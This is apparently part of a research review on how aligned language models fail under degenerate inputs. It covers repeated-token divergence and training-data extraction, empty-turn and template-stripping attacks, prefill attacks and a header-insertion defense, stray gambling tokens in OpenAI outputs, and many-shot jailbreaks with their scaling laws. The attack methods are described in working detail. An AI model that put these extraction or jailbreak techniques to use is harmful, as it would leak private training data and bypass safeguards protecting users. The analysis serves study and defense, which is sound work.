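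To test whether these neurons were responsible, the researchers zeroed the output of those that contributed most to the BOS token's hidden state. The hidden states of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens became much smaller. The same test had the same effect in three other models, with different neurons in each.

| Model | Kind | Repeats needed to create sinks | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|
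| LLaMA-1 7B | Base | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Base | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Instruction-tuned | 1,200 | 2 |

The ablation is good causal evidence that the same neurons amplify first tokens and repeated ones. It is weaker evidence about what the model writes next, because it measured the size of hidden states and not whether the model diverged.

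Later work supports most of this account. Sun and colleagues independently located the amplification in Llama 2 7B in the same feed-forward block. They also explained why a large hidden state attracts attention. The amplification affects only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, always in nearly the same proportions. The model rescales the hidden state before the next attention block, and those few numbers dominate the result. All amplified tokens therefore have almost identical keys, and many heads learn during training to give that key a high score.

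*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the role of self-attention. The researchers forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself in five base models. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads in which this token was a sink rose from under 1% to 84%. It rose to between 47% and 74% in three of the others, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. By contrast, changing the position information in the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any model.

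Kiya's team also used runs of 64 identical tokens with no BOS token. In Llama 3.2 3B, every token in the run had the extreme values typical of a sink. When the team put one different token near the start, the effect faded in the positions after it. This fits Yona's finding that a run following a normal prompt needs hundreds or thousands of copies to disrupt the model. It may also help explain why words of two or three tokens rarely made OpenAI's models diverge when the models wrote out the repetitions themselves. Alternating tokens have different values, so their average never converges to the value of a single token.

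The details vary between models. Yona and colleagues saw this behavior of the first attention layer only in Llama 2. The repeated-token effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B, two of the five models Kiya tested. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to other components, including its position vectors, and concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures.

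### Similar tokens and a patch

The circuit suggested that exact repetition might not be necessary. In Llama 2, different heads in the first layer mark different groups of tokens, and one head is enough to mark many of them. Yona and colleagues found that two different tokens from the same group could both receive the first-token mark. The hidden states of both tokens then became far larger than those of ordinary tokens, even though no word was repeated and there was no BOS token.

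A filter that searches for repeated strings, like the one OpenAI introduced, would not detect such an input. It remains unclear how serious this problem is, because the researchers did not measure how often these inputs cause a model to leak training data.

They also designed a patch that acts on the circuit directly. It records how strongly a sink neuron responds to the second token of the input, which is normally a "no sink" response, and then sets the neuron to that value for every later token. The true first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one through that neuron.

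On five standard benchmarks, the patch changed LLaMA-2's scores by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The largest change was a drop of 1.83 points for LLaMA-1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. These changes are small, but Mistral's consistent losses suggest that the patch can slightly reduce performance.

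The evidence that the patch prevents divergence consists of a few sample outputs. Divergence rates measured before and after patching would show much more convincingly that the extra sinks cause the divergence. The patch also does not change the softmax formula, so a long run of repeated tokens still reduces the prompt's share of attention. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch does not fully remove the weakness.

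### Does repetition imitate the start of a new document?

Nasr and colleagues suggested that a long run of one word acts like the special token that separates documents in pretraining. A model learns to ignore everything before that token, since the next document is usually unrelated, so a long run might make it start afresh.

The researchers had some evidence from LLaMA 7B, which uses its BOS token in a similar way. As a word was repeated, its query vectors in the last layer became increasingly similar to the BOS token's. Random text did not have this effect. They took this to mean that the model was predicting the next token much as it would at the start of a document.

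This idea is largely compatible with the sink circuit, which explains why repeated tokens come to resemble the BOS token, but the two differ on what the model should write next. A complete reset would leave no trace of the repeated word, whereas under the theorem the model approaches the state it would be in if its entire input were that one word. The theorem fits the ChatGPT results better, since repeating "poem" tended to produce poems.

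It may also explain the burst of uncertainty that Ko and colleagues observed before memorized text. The next token should be easy to predict after a thousand copies of a word, but it could be almost anything after a single word with no context.

Ko's team measured this uncertainty as entropy, where b bits correspond to a choice among 2^b equally likely tokens. They compared the average entropy over the five tokens before each memorized passage with the average over the first five tokens of outputs that contained no memorized passage. For prompts made of random tokens, entropy averaged 6.64 bits before memorized passages (about 100 equally likely tokens) and 6.10 bits in the other outputs (about 69). In a test that used further training followed by Wikipedia snippets, the averages were 7.21 bits (about 148 tokens) and 3.81 bits (about 14).

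Neither measurement came from repeated words, for which the only evidence is a single memorized passage. The first difference is also small, and the comparison mixes tokens from different points in the output. Ko and colleagues say sustained high entropy is necessary for extracting memorized text, which is a strong claim to make from such limited data.

Maximizing entropy can be far from sufficient to make an aligned model reproduce training data. On Llama 2 70B Chat, prompts designed to do this produced an exact copy of training data in only 1.2% of outputs, although they were very effective against the base model. Random tokens did equally well.

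### What remains unexplained

In Yona's tests on Llama 2, some words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", created no sinks however often they were repeated. The theorem applies to every token, so each of these words should eventually look as though it stood alone. It should then become a sink, as almost any token does in first position. Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B's entire vocabulary in first position and found the extreme values characteristic of sinks for 99.65% of tokens. The exceptions in the models they tested were mainly rare characters from little-used scripts, so a common word like "dust" is unlikely to be among them.

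These words may converge too slowly. Some heads may give the prefix so much more attention than each copy that even 1,200 copies don't outweigh it. Yona and colleagues say only that other factors must be involved. Kiya and colleagues also don't explain why the effect depends on the token in Mistral and Pythia, though they suggest comparing the tokens' value vectors.

ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions, but the most sensitive model in Yona's table needed 450 to form sinks. GPT-3.5 Turbo may simply be more sensitive, models may begin to diverge before sinks have fully formed, or something else may contribute. Outside researchers cannot tell which without access to the model's weights.

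The largest gap in this explanation is that the attention sink circuit shows how a model could lose track of its prompt, but not why it would then write a memorized passage rather than any other text. Yona and colleagues list the mechanism of the leak as an open problem. In their own example, Pythia 12B wrote a paragraph about 3D printing after 50 copies of the word "as". The paragraph paraphrases a website in the training data instead of copying it, so it does not count as memorized text.

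High entropy may be part of the link between attention sinks and copied text. A model that is very uncertain might by chance produce the opening words of a passage it has memorized, after which each following word is easy to predict. This would fit the finding that models that all diverge copy very different amounts of text, since the amount would depend on how much a model has memorized and how likely it is to produce an opening. No one has yet traced a single run from the formation of sinks through rising entropy to a copied passage.

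Newer architectures could help separate these causes. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models include a learned sink, an extra parameter that absorbs attention without belonging to any token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that when the Chinese developer MiniMax tried this design, the first token still acted as a sink in several heads. Gated models like those Sun's team trained would be a cleaner test, since they have almost no sinks but still use softmax. If they diverged on repeated words as readily as other models, dilution would be the more important cause. If they kept repeating, that would suggest the sinks were.

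### A weakness that base models share

None of these mechanisms depends on post-training. Dilution follows from the softmax formula, and the theorem holds whatever data a model was trained on. Models do have to learn the sink circuit, but they learn it in pretraining. Gu and colleagues trained small models from scratch and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000.

Instruction tuning leaves attention sinks mostly unchanged. By Gu's measure, the first token was a sink in 92.5% of heads in the base version of Llama 2 7B and 92.9% in the chat version. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 99.0% and 98.9%. Mistral 7B changed the most, from 97.5% to 88.3%. Yona and colleagues found the repetition circuit in four models, two of which were base models, and all five of Kiya's models were base models.

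Even thorough safety training would not change how softmax divides attention, so divergence alone is not evidence that alignment is shallow. Post-training could still make divergence less common, for example by teaching a model to stop after a few dozen repetitions or to decline the task, but the underlying weakness would remain.

In an aligned model, the context lost to long repetition includes the chat template and the instructions that normally elicit assistant behavior. The model is then in nearly the same position as if it had received a single word with no template. Its output depends on how far its assistant training generalizes to inputs without those cues.

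## Empty prompts, missing chat markers and meaningless tokens

Long repetition leaves the chat template in place but weakens its influence. People who run an open-weight model themselves can instead omit part or all of the template, or the message itself. The results of doing so help distinguish between two explanations of why assistant behavior disappears on degenerate inputs.

These inputs may cancel the effect of post-training, so that the model behaves like the base model. Alternatively, the post-training may be intact, but the model learned to act as an assistant when certain cues are present, and these inputs lack them. In the first case, the output should look like pretraining text. In the second, it should still show traces of post-training, and adding the missing cue should restore the assistant behavior.

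### Sampling from an empty user turn

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 Instruct only the header that opens the user's turn and let it continue. The model wrote a question a user might ask. The researchers then sent each question back in the full template, and the model answered it. They collected 4 million questions and answers this way.

More than half of the questions generated by the 70-billion-parameter model were requests for information. Most of the rest concerned creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. A random sample of web pages would contain a very different mix of content.

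The header is a strong cue because it normally appears only in post-training, even though the paper's subtitle describes this as prompting a model "with nothing". When a user sends a blank message in a chat app, the app also adds the header that opens the assistant's turn, so the model writes a reply rather than a question.

The model's ability to write users' questions is a little surprising, because developers often train a model only to predict the replies in their examples, not the questions. Xu and colleagues report that their method works even on models trained this way. They suggest that models retain an implicit memory of the questions, but leave this for later research.

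In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2 13B, which has public training data. They sampled a million outputs by prompting the model with the opening of the chat template, then searched 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

Comparing the texts character by character revealed almost no copying, so the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Identical vectors score 1. One output was an arithmetic question with the same sum, correct answer and worked solution as a training example, but different wrong options. The character comparison scored the pair at 0.70 and the embedding model at 0.986.

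The researchers count every score above 0.95 as memorization and estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of it. The 0.95 threshold is a much looser standard than the 50-token exact match in the ChatGPT study, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning from a Qwen 2.5 base model, also reproduced some of its reinforcement learning data. It wrote out a polynomial division problem from its training set word for word, then solved it. Training made the model more likely to generate many of the training questions, even though reinforcement learning rewards only the answers. In some cases, the probability of a question rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues do not know what causes this.

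The extracted text also worked as training data. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with a version trained on the original data. The two models scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks, but on a test of following precise instructions, the model trained on extracted data scored 50% and the other scored 66%.

To check whether the chat header mattered, the researchers also sampled 1,000 outputs from the BOS token alone. The closest match scored 0.857 on average, compared with 0.892 with the user header, so the header moves the output only slightly toward post-training data. The comparison does not include OLMo 2's base model, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.857 comes from post-training. The model was also more likely to output examples when similar ones had appeared earlier in training, so some of this text may have more than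 one origin.

Even so, these results show that an input with no content does not always make a model produce text like its pretraining data. A model that writes a user's question is continuing a text, as a base model would, but much of what these aligned models write comes from post-training. A tester who noticed only that the model had stopped replying might wrongly conclude that post-training had no effect on the output.

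### Harmful requests without the chat markers

Leaving out the markers affects safety more directly. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three small aligned models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They removed the tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of turns, then the markers for the user and assistant roles, and finally the entire template. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with, according to an automatic grader.

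| Model | Full template | No start or end tokens | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B IT | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

Llama's compliance almost tripled without the template, while Gemma's hardly changed, so refusal depends on the template much more in some models than in others. Qwen complied most often when only the role markers were removed. This suggests that the template doesn't simply switch post-training on, because removing all of it should then have raised compliance the most. A partial template may be an unfamiliar input that disrupts refusal more than plain text does.

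All three models still did not comply with most of the requests. Some of these responses may not have been refusals, because unrelated text would also count as safe. The researchers did not test the corresponding base models, so the figures show that safety behavior weakened but not whether it became more like a base model's.

Their main experiment is further evidence that refusals depend partly on the format. They trained two versions of each model on harmless instructions, using a larger model's predictions as an additional target. The instructions were in the chat template for one version and in plain text for the other. The next table shows the effect on Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench.

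| Gemma 2 2B IT | Tested with template | Tested without template |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| After training on plain text | 19.2% | 41.0% |
| After training with the template | 51.4% | 71.5% |

Training Gemma on plain text weakened its refusals mainly on plain text, as one would expect if it had learned separate responses to plain text and the chat template. But training with the template weakened refusals more in both formats. Gemma's refusals therefore depend partly on the template's markers and partly on something the two formats share. The pattern is less regular in the other models. For example, Llama became much more compliant on HarmBench, tested with its template, even after training on plain text.

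Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless examples in the chat template overwrites the link between the chat markers and refusal. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues had already identified chat templates as the source of a common vulnerability in aligned models.

### The tokens between the request and the reply

The markers at the end of a chat template are the last tokens a model processes before it replies. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so only the markers after a request can carry information about it. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* whether refusal in aligned models depends on these markers.

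They compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. On harmful requests, attention at the final position tended to shift from the request toward the markers after it. Because attention weights do not show what determines the reply, they also changed the hidden states directly.

One experiment ran a harmful request through a model and replaced some of the model's hidden states with those from a harmless request. If this made the model more likely to comply, the replaced states must have influenced the decision. Replacing the states of the chat markers had a larger effect than replacing those of the request itself. In another test, changing only the marker positions led models to comply with harmful requests whose wording was unchanged.

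Leong and colleagues conclude that safety behavior is "anchored" in the template, and that common jailbreaks work by disturbing the information there. There is good evidence that the model's safety decision depends on the template's token positions. But information has to pass through the last few tokens before a reply whatever those tokens are, so these experiments do not show whether the markers themselves matter or only their position.

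### Restoring refusals in the middle of a reply

A more informative test is to put a header where one does not normally appear. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) did this to defend against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. On one benchmark, a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models.

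The defense pauses the reply at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It inserts a new assistant header into a copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original reply and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the reply. The defense does not change the model's weights.

Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on four benchmarks when its reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. When a fresh header followed that text, it refused in 79% to 94% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% when its reply opened with 100 tokens of harmful text, but adding the header restored the rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

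Gemma rarely refused harmless questions when given the new header. It refused at most 0.6% of questions on seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and 6.2% on XSTest, which consists of harmless questions containing words that sound alarming. The model's response to the header therefore depends on the preceding text.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the signal behind these refusals. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell harmful replies from benign ones using the model's hidden states, sampled every 25 tokens from 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations. The probe was over 99.5% accurate across several model families when it used the hidden state of an inserted header token, and consistently less accurate when it used that of the reply's last token.

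Inserted tokens from the assistant header, including the bare word "assistant", gave a much clearer signal than an inserted line break. A line break in the same place has access to the same earlier text, so position alone does not explain why the header works better. This helps answer the question that Leong's experiments left open.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the header was less effective at producing refusals, although a probe still detected harmful text almost perfectly. Zhang's team describes the signal as an "innate" sense of harmfulness, but they ran these tests only on post-trained models. A base model might also represent harmful and harmless text differently, because the texts differ in content.

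The restored refusals are therefore stronger evidence than the probe. A few tokens cannot retrain a model, so if they bring refusals back, the model must still have its safety training. In prefill attacks, at least, it has only passed the point in the conversation where that training normally takes effect. A new header lets the model start a new reply, and the start of a reply is where it learned to refuse.

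### Tokens the model barely met in training

Some inputs are degenerate because they contain tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Developers build a vocabulary before they train the model, by finding strings that occur often in a large collection of text and giving each one its own token. If they then clean that text, or train the model on different text, some of these strings may almost disappear from the training data. The model still has a vector for each of these tokens, but it has had little chance to learn what they mean. Researchers call them under-trained tokens, and in 2024 Land and Bartolo studied how to find them.

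OpenAI's vocabulary probably includes many such tokens. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) discusses them in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article on why ChatGPT puts pornographic and gambling advertisements in chat titles. With GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI switched to a vocabulary that represents many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Many of those phrases are advertisements because spam sites repeat the same slogans so often. The article cites a 2025 study that found 96 of the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens related to gambling, pornography or pirated video.

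ChatGPT gives irrelevant answers when asked to repeat or explain some of these phrases, according to 爱范儿. If a token was almost absent from pretraining, the base model never learned to handle it either, so the aligned model has no earlier behavior to revert to. This failure is therefore not well described as a lost layer of training or a missing cue.

### Gambling advertisements in coding sessions and chat titles

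In early 2026, tokens of this kind began appearing in the output of OpenAI's models. In a post on the company's developer forum, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported that the coding agent Codex was writing Chinese gambling terms into messages and files. Other users soon described the same problem.

One of them posted a log from February 20. GPT-5.3-Codex had just described, in Japanese, a plan for testing some software and asked whether it was acceptable. It then wrote a row of plus and hash signs, the word "assistant", the name of a tool, an Armenian word, a Chinese phrase about winning the lottery and the word "json", followed by a correctly written command to print the date.

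According to a follow-up post in the thread, the Chinese text appeared only when the context was long, and an earlier Codex model did not produce it on the same task. In the log, the model was processing about 38,000 tokens, or 15% of its limit, which is long for a conversation but ordinary for a coding agent. Most of the text presumably had meaningful content, so the input was not degenerate in the way an empty turn is, even though the output resembles the nonsense that degenerate inputs can produce.

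The problem also appeared outside Codex. *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, another forum thread, describes a GPT-5.2 chat model that wrote gambling advertisements instead of using a tool, then repeated the tool's name until the user restarted the server. The model's instructions contained no Chinese, and it could not search the web. Users reported similar failures with GPT-5.4 in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*. According to 爱范儿, gambling phrases began appearing in mid-August at the end of the conversation titles ChatGPT generates.

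For months, OpenAI's support staff asked users for logs and directed them to existing threads. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI first acknowledged the problem on July 25, when its support account wrote that it expected future model updates to fix the issue. The reported statement did not include a cause. By September, the phrases had become less common in titles and had almost vanished from replies.

Many users reported this text from several OpenAI models, so it is well established that the models produced it. The explanations are mostly guesses. Some forum users suspected hidden advertising or a security breach but offered no evidence for either. Others blamed gambling spam in the training data.

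爱范儿 proposes that the model behind the titles sometimes fails to stop when a title is finished, then picks meaningless tokens from a vocabulary full of advertisements. One title supports the first half of this explanation. After the Chinese words for "create comic", it continued with a Kannada word for "picture" and a fragment of English reasoning about limiting the title to one to four words. The model had evidently continued past the end of its answer, and the extra text was typical of a reasoning model's output rather than text from a web page.

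The second half is more plausible than the idea that the model learned from too much spam. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, the user reports that ChatGPT could not translate the Chinese phrases and treated them as gibberish, while Google's Gemini translated them easily. A model trained on thousands of gambling advertisements should at least recognize the phrases.

But under-trained tokens should be very unlikely outputs, since they were almost never the next token in pretraining. The vocabulary may explain which meaningless phrases appear, but not why any of them become likely enough for the model to generate.

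The models seem to have been trying to make ordinary tool calls but writing other tokens in place of some of the control tokens. In a tool-call format that OpenAI has published, the model labels the call "commentary", names the tool, and writes a control token followed by "json" and the details of the call. The Armenian word in the February log means "commentary", and the lottery phrase comes immediately before "json", where the control token should be. Another log from the same thread contains a Telugu word for "comment" with the English letters "ary" attached.

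This reading is an inference from a few logs, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. It could also help explain why these particular tokens appear. Control tokens and under-trained tokens are both rare or absent in pretraining, so the model's vectors for them may have stayed similar. If so, post-training that makes a control token likely at a certain point could also make some of the gambling tokens more likely there.

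Software settings may also contribute. The user in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the problem after removing both settings. The user who reported the GPT-5.4 failures had also turned off parallel calls. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, and the settings don't obviously explain the chat titles.

If the models were attempting tool calls, they had not returned to base model behavior. Models learn to make tool calls in post-training, and in the February log the model got the tool's name and the command right. OpenAI could test this explanation by checking how much probability its models assigned to the control token and to the gambling phrases just before each failure.

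## Long prompts filled with examples or filler

A long prompt can make an aligned model stop refusing even when the chat template is intact and the request at the end is clear. The request may follow tens of thousands of tokens of example conversations, essays or placeholder text. If the text shows an assistant behaving badly, the model may continue the pattern. The model may also handle very long inputs poorly whatever they contain, in which case its refusals would fail along with its other skills. These two explanations are easy to confuse because adding examples also adds length.

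### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations. The model then translates the next English word without being instructed to. Researchers call each example in the prompt a shot.

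"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" first demonstrated in-context learning in GPT-3, a base model, so the ability does not come from post-training. Developers have good reason to preserve it, since examples are often the easiest way for users to show a model what they want. But the model may also follow examples that show an assistant doing things post-training taught it to refuse.

### Hundreds of harmful examples

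Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* with prompts containing up to several hundred examples. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent.) They had a separate model, one without harmlessness training, write harmful questions and compliant answers. They then shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added a final question and sent everything to the target model as a single query.

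The researchers measured three kinds of behavior: helping with harmful requests, giving yes-or-no answers that suggest traits such as psychopathy, and insulting the user in reply to a harmless question. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions. About 128 examples were enough to make every model adopt the undesired behavior.

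The examples did not have to match the final question if they were varied enough. When the question concerned deception, a mix of examples from every other harmful category worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples only about discrimination had no effect. The model had apparently learned something broader than how to answer one type of question, perhaps that the assistant in this conversation answers everything.

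### The power law

Counting harmful replies reveals little when a model almost never gives one. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of undesired replies, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to them. A reply with a probability of 1% scores about 4.6, and a certain reply scores zero. The average score fell with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

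negative log-likelihood ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the score falls as the number of examples grows, and K is the floor the score approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, where C determines the intercept and α the slope.

Performance on harmless tasks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions, followed the same kind of law. This is good evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning, which makes it hard to prevent without weakening an ability people use. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, as they tend to do on other tasks.

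The researchers changed the labels in the example conversations by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes affected the intercept much more than the slope. If anything, they made the attack more effective, possibly because the prompts looked less like the conversations used in post-training.

Anil and colleagues repeated their measurements at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, making an undesired reply less likely for any given number of examples, but hardly changed the slope, which describes how quickly such replies become more likely as examples are added. The same happened when they trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them on longer prompts.

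A hypothetical example shows why the slope matters. Suppose α is 0.5, K is zero and C is 16. After 64 examples, the score is 16/8, or 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Now suppose more safety training doubles C to 32. With a single example, the model looks much safer, because the probability of the undesired reply drops from about one in 9 million to one in 79 trillion. But an attacker can bring the score back to 2 (32/16) with 256 examples, only four times as many as before.

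If training had instead left C at 16 and halved α to 0.25, the attacker would need 4,096 examples. A higher intercept may adequately protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but it protects less as context windows grow. Anil and colleagues also found that adding a second jailbreak to each example could reduce the number of examples needed.

The power law describes probabilities, which are only loosely related to what a model writes. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies fell steadily in Llama 3.1 8B while the attack's success rate stayed near zero for most numbers of examples. The paper also notes that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as any context gets longer. A falling curve is therefore a warning sign, but researchers still have to check whether the model complies.

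### Examples as evidence about the task

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), suggests why post-training might move the intercept without changing the slope. On this account, a model behaves as if it were inferring which of several tasks its prompt comes from. It starts with a prior probability for each task, and each example shifts the probabilities toward the tasks that make that example likely.

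Suppose a model initially assigns odds of one to a million that it is continuing a conversation with an assistant that answers anything. If each harmful example is four times as likely in such a conversation as in a normal one, ten examples bring the odds to about even, because 4^10 is roughly a million. If post-training lowers the initial odds to one to a trillion but each example still multiplies the odds by four, it takes 20 examples to reach about even odds.

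Arora and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on artificial data from five known sources, then fine-tuning them to favor one source. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the models' priors over the sources and left their knowledge of the other sources in place. Direct preference optimization changed that knowledge more and even lowered the probability of text from the favored source.

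The Bayesian formula also fit the behavior of seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, but so did formulas with no Bayesian assumptions. The Bayesian formula's average error was 16.3% of the mean value, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tests a related theory on prompts that contain images. It fits a logistic formula to jailbreak success rates in some settings, then uses it to predict the rates in others, with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. The formula would be useful for forecasting how a longer attack will perform, although other theories could lead to a similar S-shaped curve.

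### Harmless examples and placeholder text

If many-shot attacks work only by teaching a model from harmful examples, replacing the examples with harmless text should stop them. Kim and colleagues tested this with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used 50 harmful questions that models refused when asked directly, and ran each experiment five times with the examples in different orders.

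The harmful version of the prompt contained 512 questions and answers from public safety datasets. Other versions contained 512 ordinary questions with helpful answers, a single exchange repeated 512 times, or lorem ipsum, which is meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The researchers also used 116 essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones at every length. Repeating a single exchange worked better than 512 different harmful ones, especially if the repeated exchange was harmless. Lorem ipsum generally worked at least as well as the harmful examples, and the essays worked even better on the Llama 3.1 models. Repetition and filler had less effect on the Qwen models.

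Kim and colleagues also filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, and the attack's success rate seemed to depend more on total length than on the number of exchanges. It typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. The first peak came after only two to four examples of average length, and the decline that followed doesn't fit a power law in which every extra example helps the attacker.

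However, all of these comparisons used a jailbreak prompt. It placed an instruction before the examples or filler saying that the model's restrictions no longer applied and that it should answer everything. Kim and colleagues had first compared three instructions, each followed by harmful examples. With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, the models mostly resisted, though they resisted less near the maximum length. The researchers used one of the two malicious instructions in the remaining experiments because it made the changes with length clearest.

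The results therefore show that filler can make a jailbreak instruction more effective, but not that lorem ipsum alone disables refusal. Testing the same filler after the ordinary instruction would separate the two effects.

Harmless examples may also teach the model to keep answering, since a prompt can show an assistant answering 512 questions without refusing any. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Essays and continuous lorem ipsum contain no assistant to imitate, so they are better evidence that length itself matters.

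### Length without a jailbreak instruction

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested padding without such an instruction. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that checks whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the task description, using random tokens, fiction, related Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They also ran harmless versions of the tasks, which makes it possible to distinguish a loss of refusals from a general loss of ability.

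Refusal rates moved in opposite directions in different models. With 200,000 random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract reports a fall to about 10%, and the results section reports a fall by half. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length.

Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. The model could no longer do the tasks at all, so when it didn't refuse a harmful task, that did not mean it was carrying it out. Its drop in refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that it lost part of its safety training. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are also hard to interpret as greater caution, because its success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something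 other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

Both models also deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came between the task and the reply. This would be expected if instructions lose influence with distance, whether through the attention dilution described earlier or because training includes few such long gaps.

Safety instructions can lose their influence this way too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a safety system prompt defended well against jailbreaks in short contexts but became less effective as harmless padding grew, until the model did worse with the prompt than without it. Dilution could explain why the prompt stopped helping, but not why it became harmful. Defenses that changed the model's activations at every token position, and so did not depend on a distant instruction, remained effective at every length.

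### Many examples as temporary fine-tuning

Another account treats in-context learning as a temporary form of training. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful examples in a prompt affect a model much as fine-tuning on them would. The effect lasts only as long as the prompt is present, because the model's stored weights don't change.

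The argument begins with a piece of algebra. A feed-forward block multiplies the output of attention, a vector a, by a matrix of weights W. Adding examples to the prompt changes that vector by some amount d, so the block now computes W(a + d). It would get the same result from the original vector a if the weights were

W + (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the added term by a gives Wd, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The examples therefore have the same effect on this calculation as a small, temporary change to the weights.

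Any text added to a prompt changes the model's internal state, even lorem ipsum. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that harmful examples move the model in the direction that training on those examples would. Their derivation does not establish this, because it starts by writing the model's new internal state as the state it would have after such a training step, which assumes the resemblance it is meant to explain. The formula also averages over the examples, so it does not by itself predict that more examples will have a larger effect.

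The researchers took the final hidden state for a fixed harmful question and plotted it along the two directions in which ordinary harmful and harmless prompts vary most. With one harmful example before the question, its hidden state lay among those of harmful prompts. As the researchers added examples, the state moved steadily toward those of harmless prompts, and with 16 examples it lay among them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both showed this drift.

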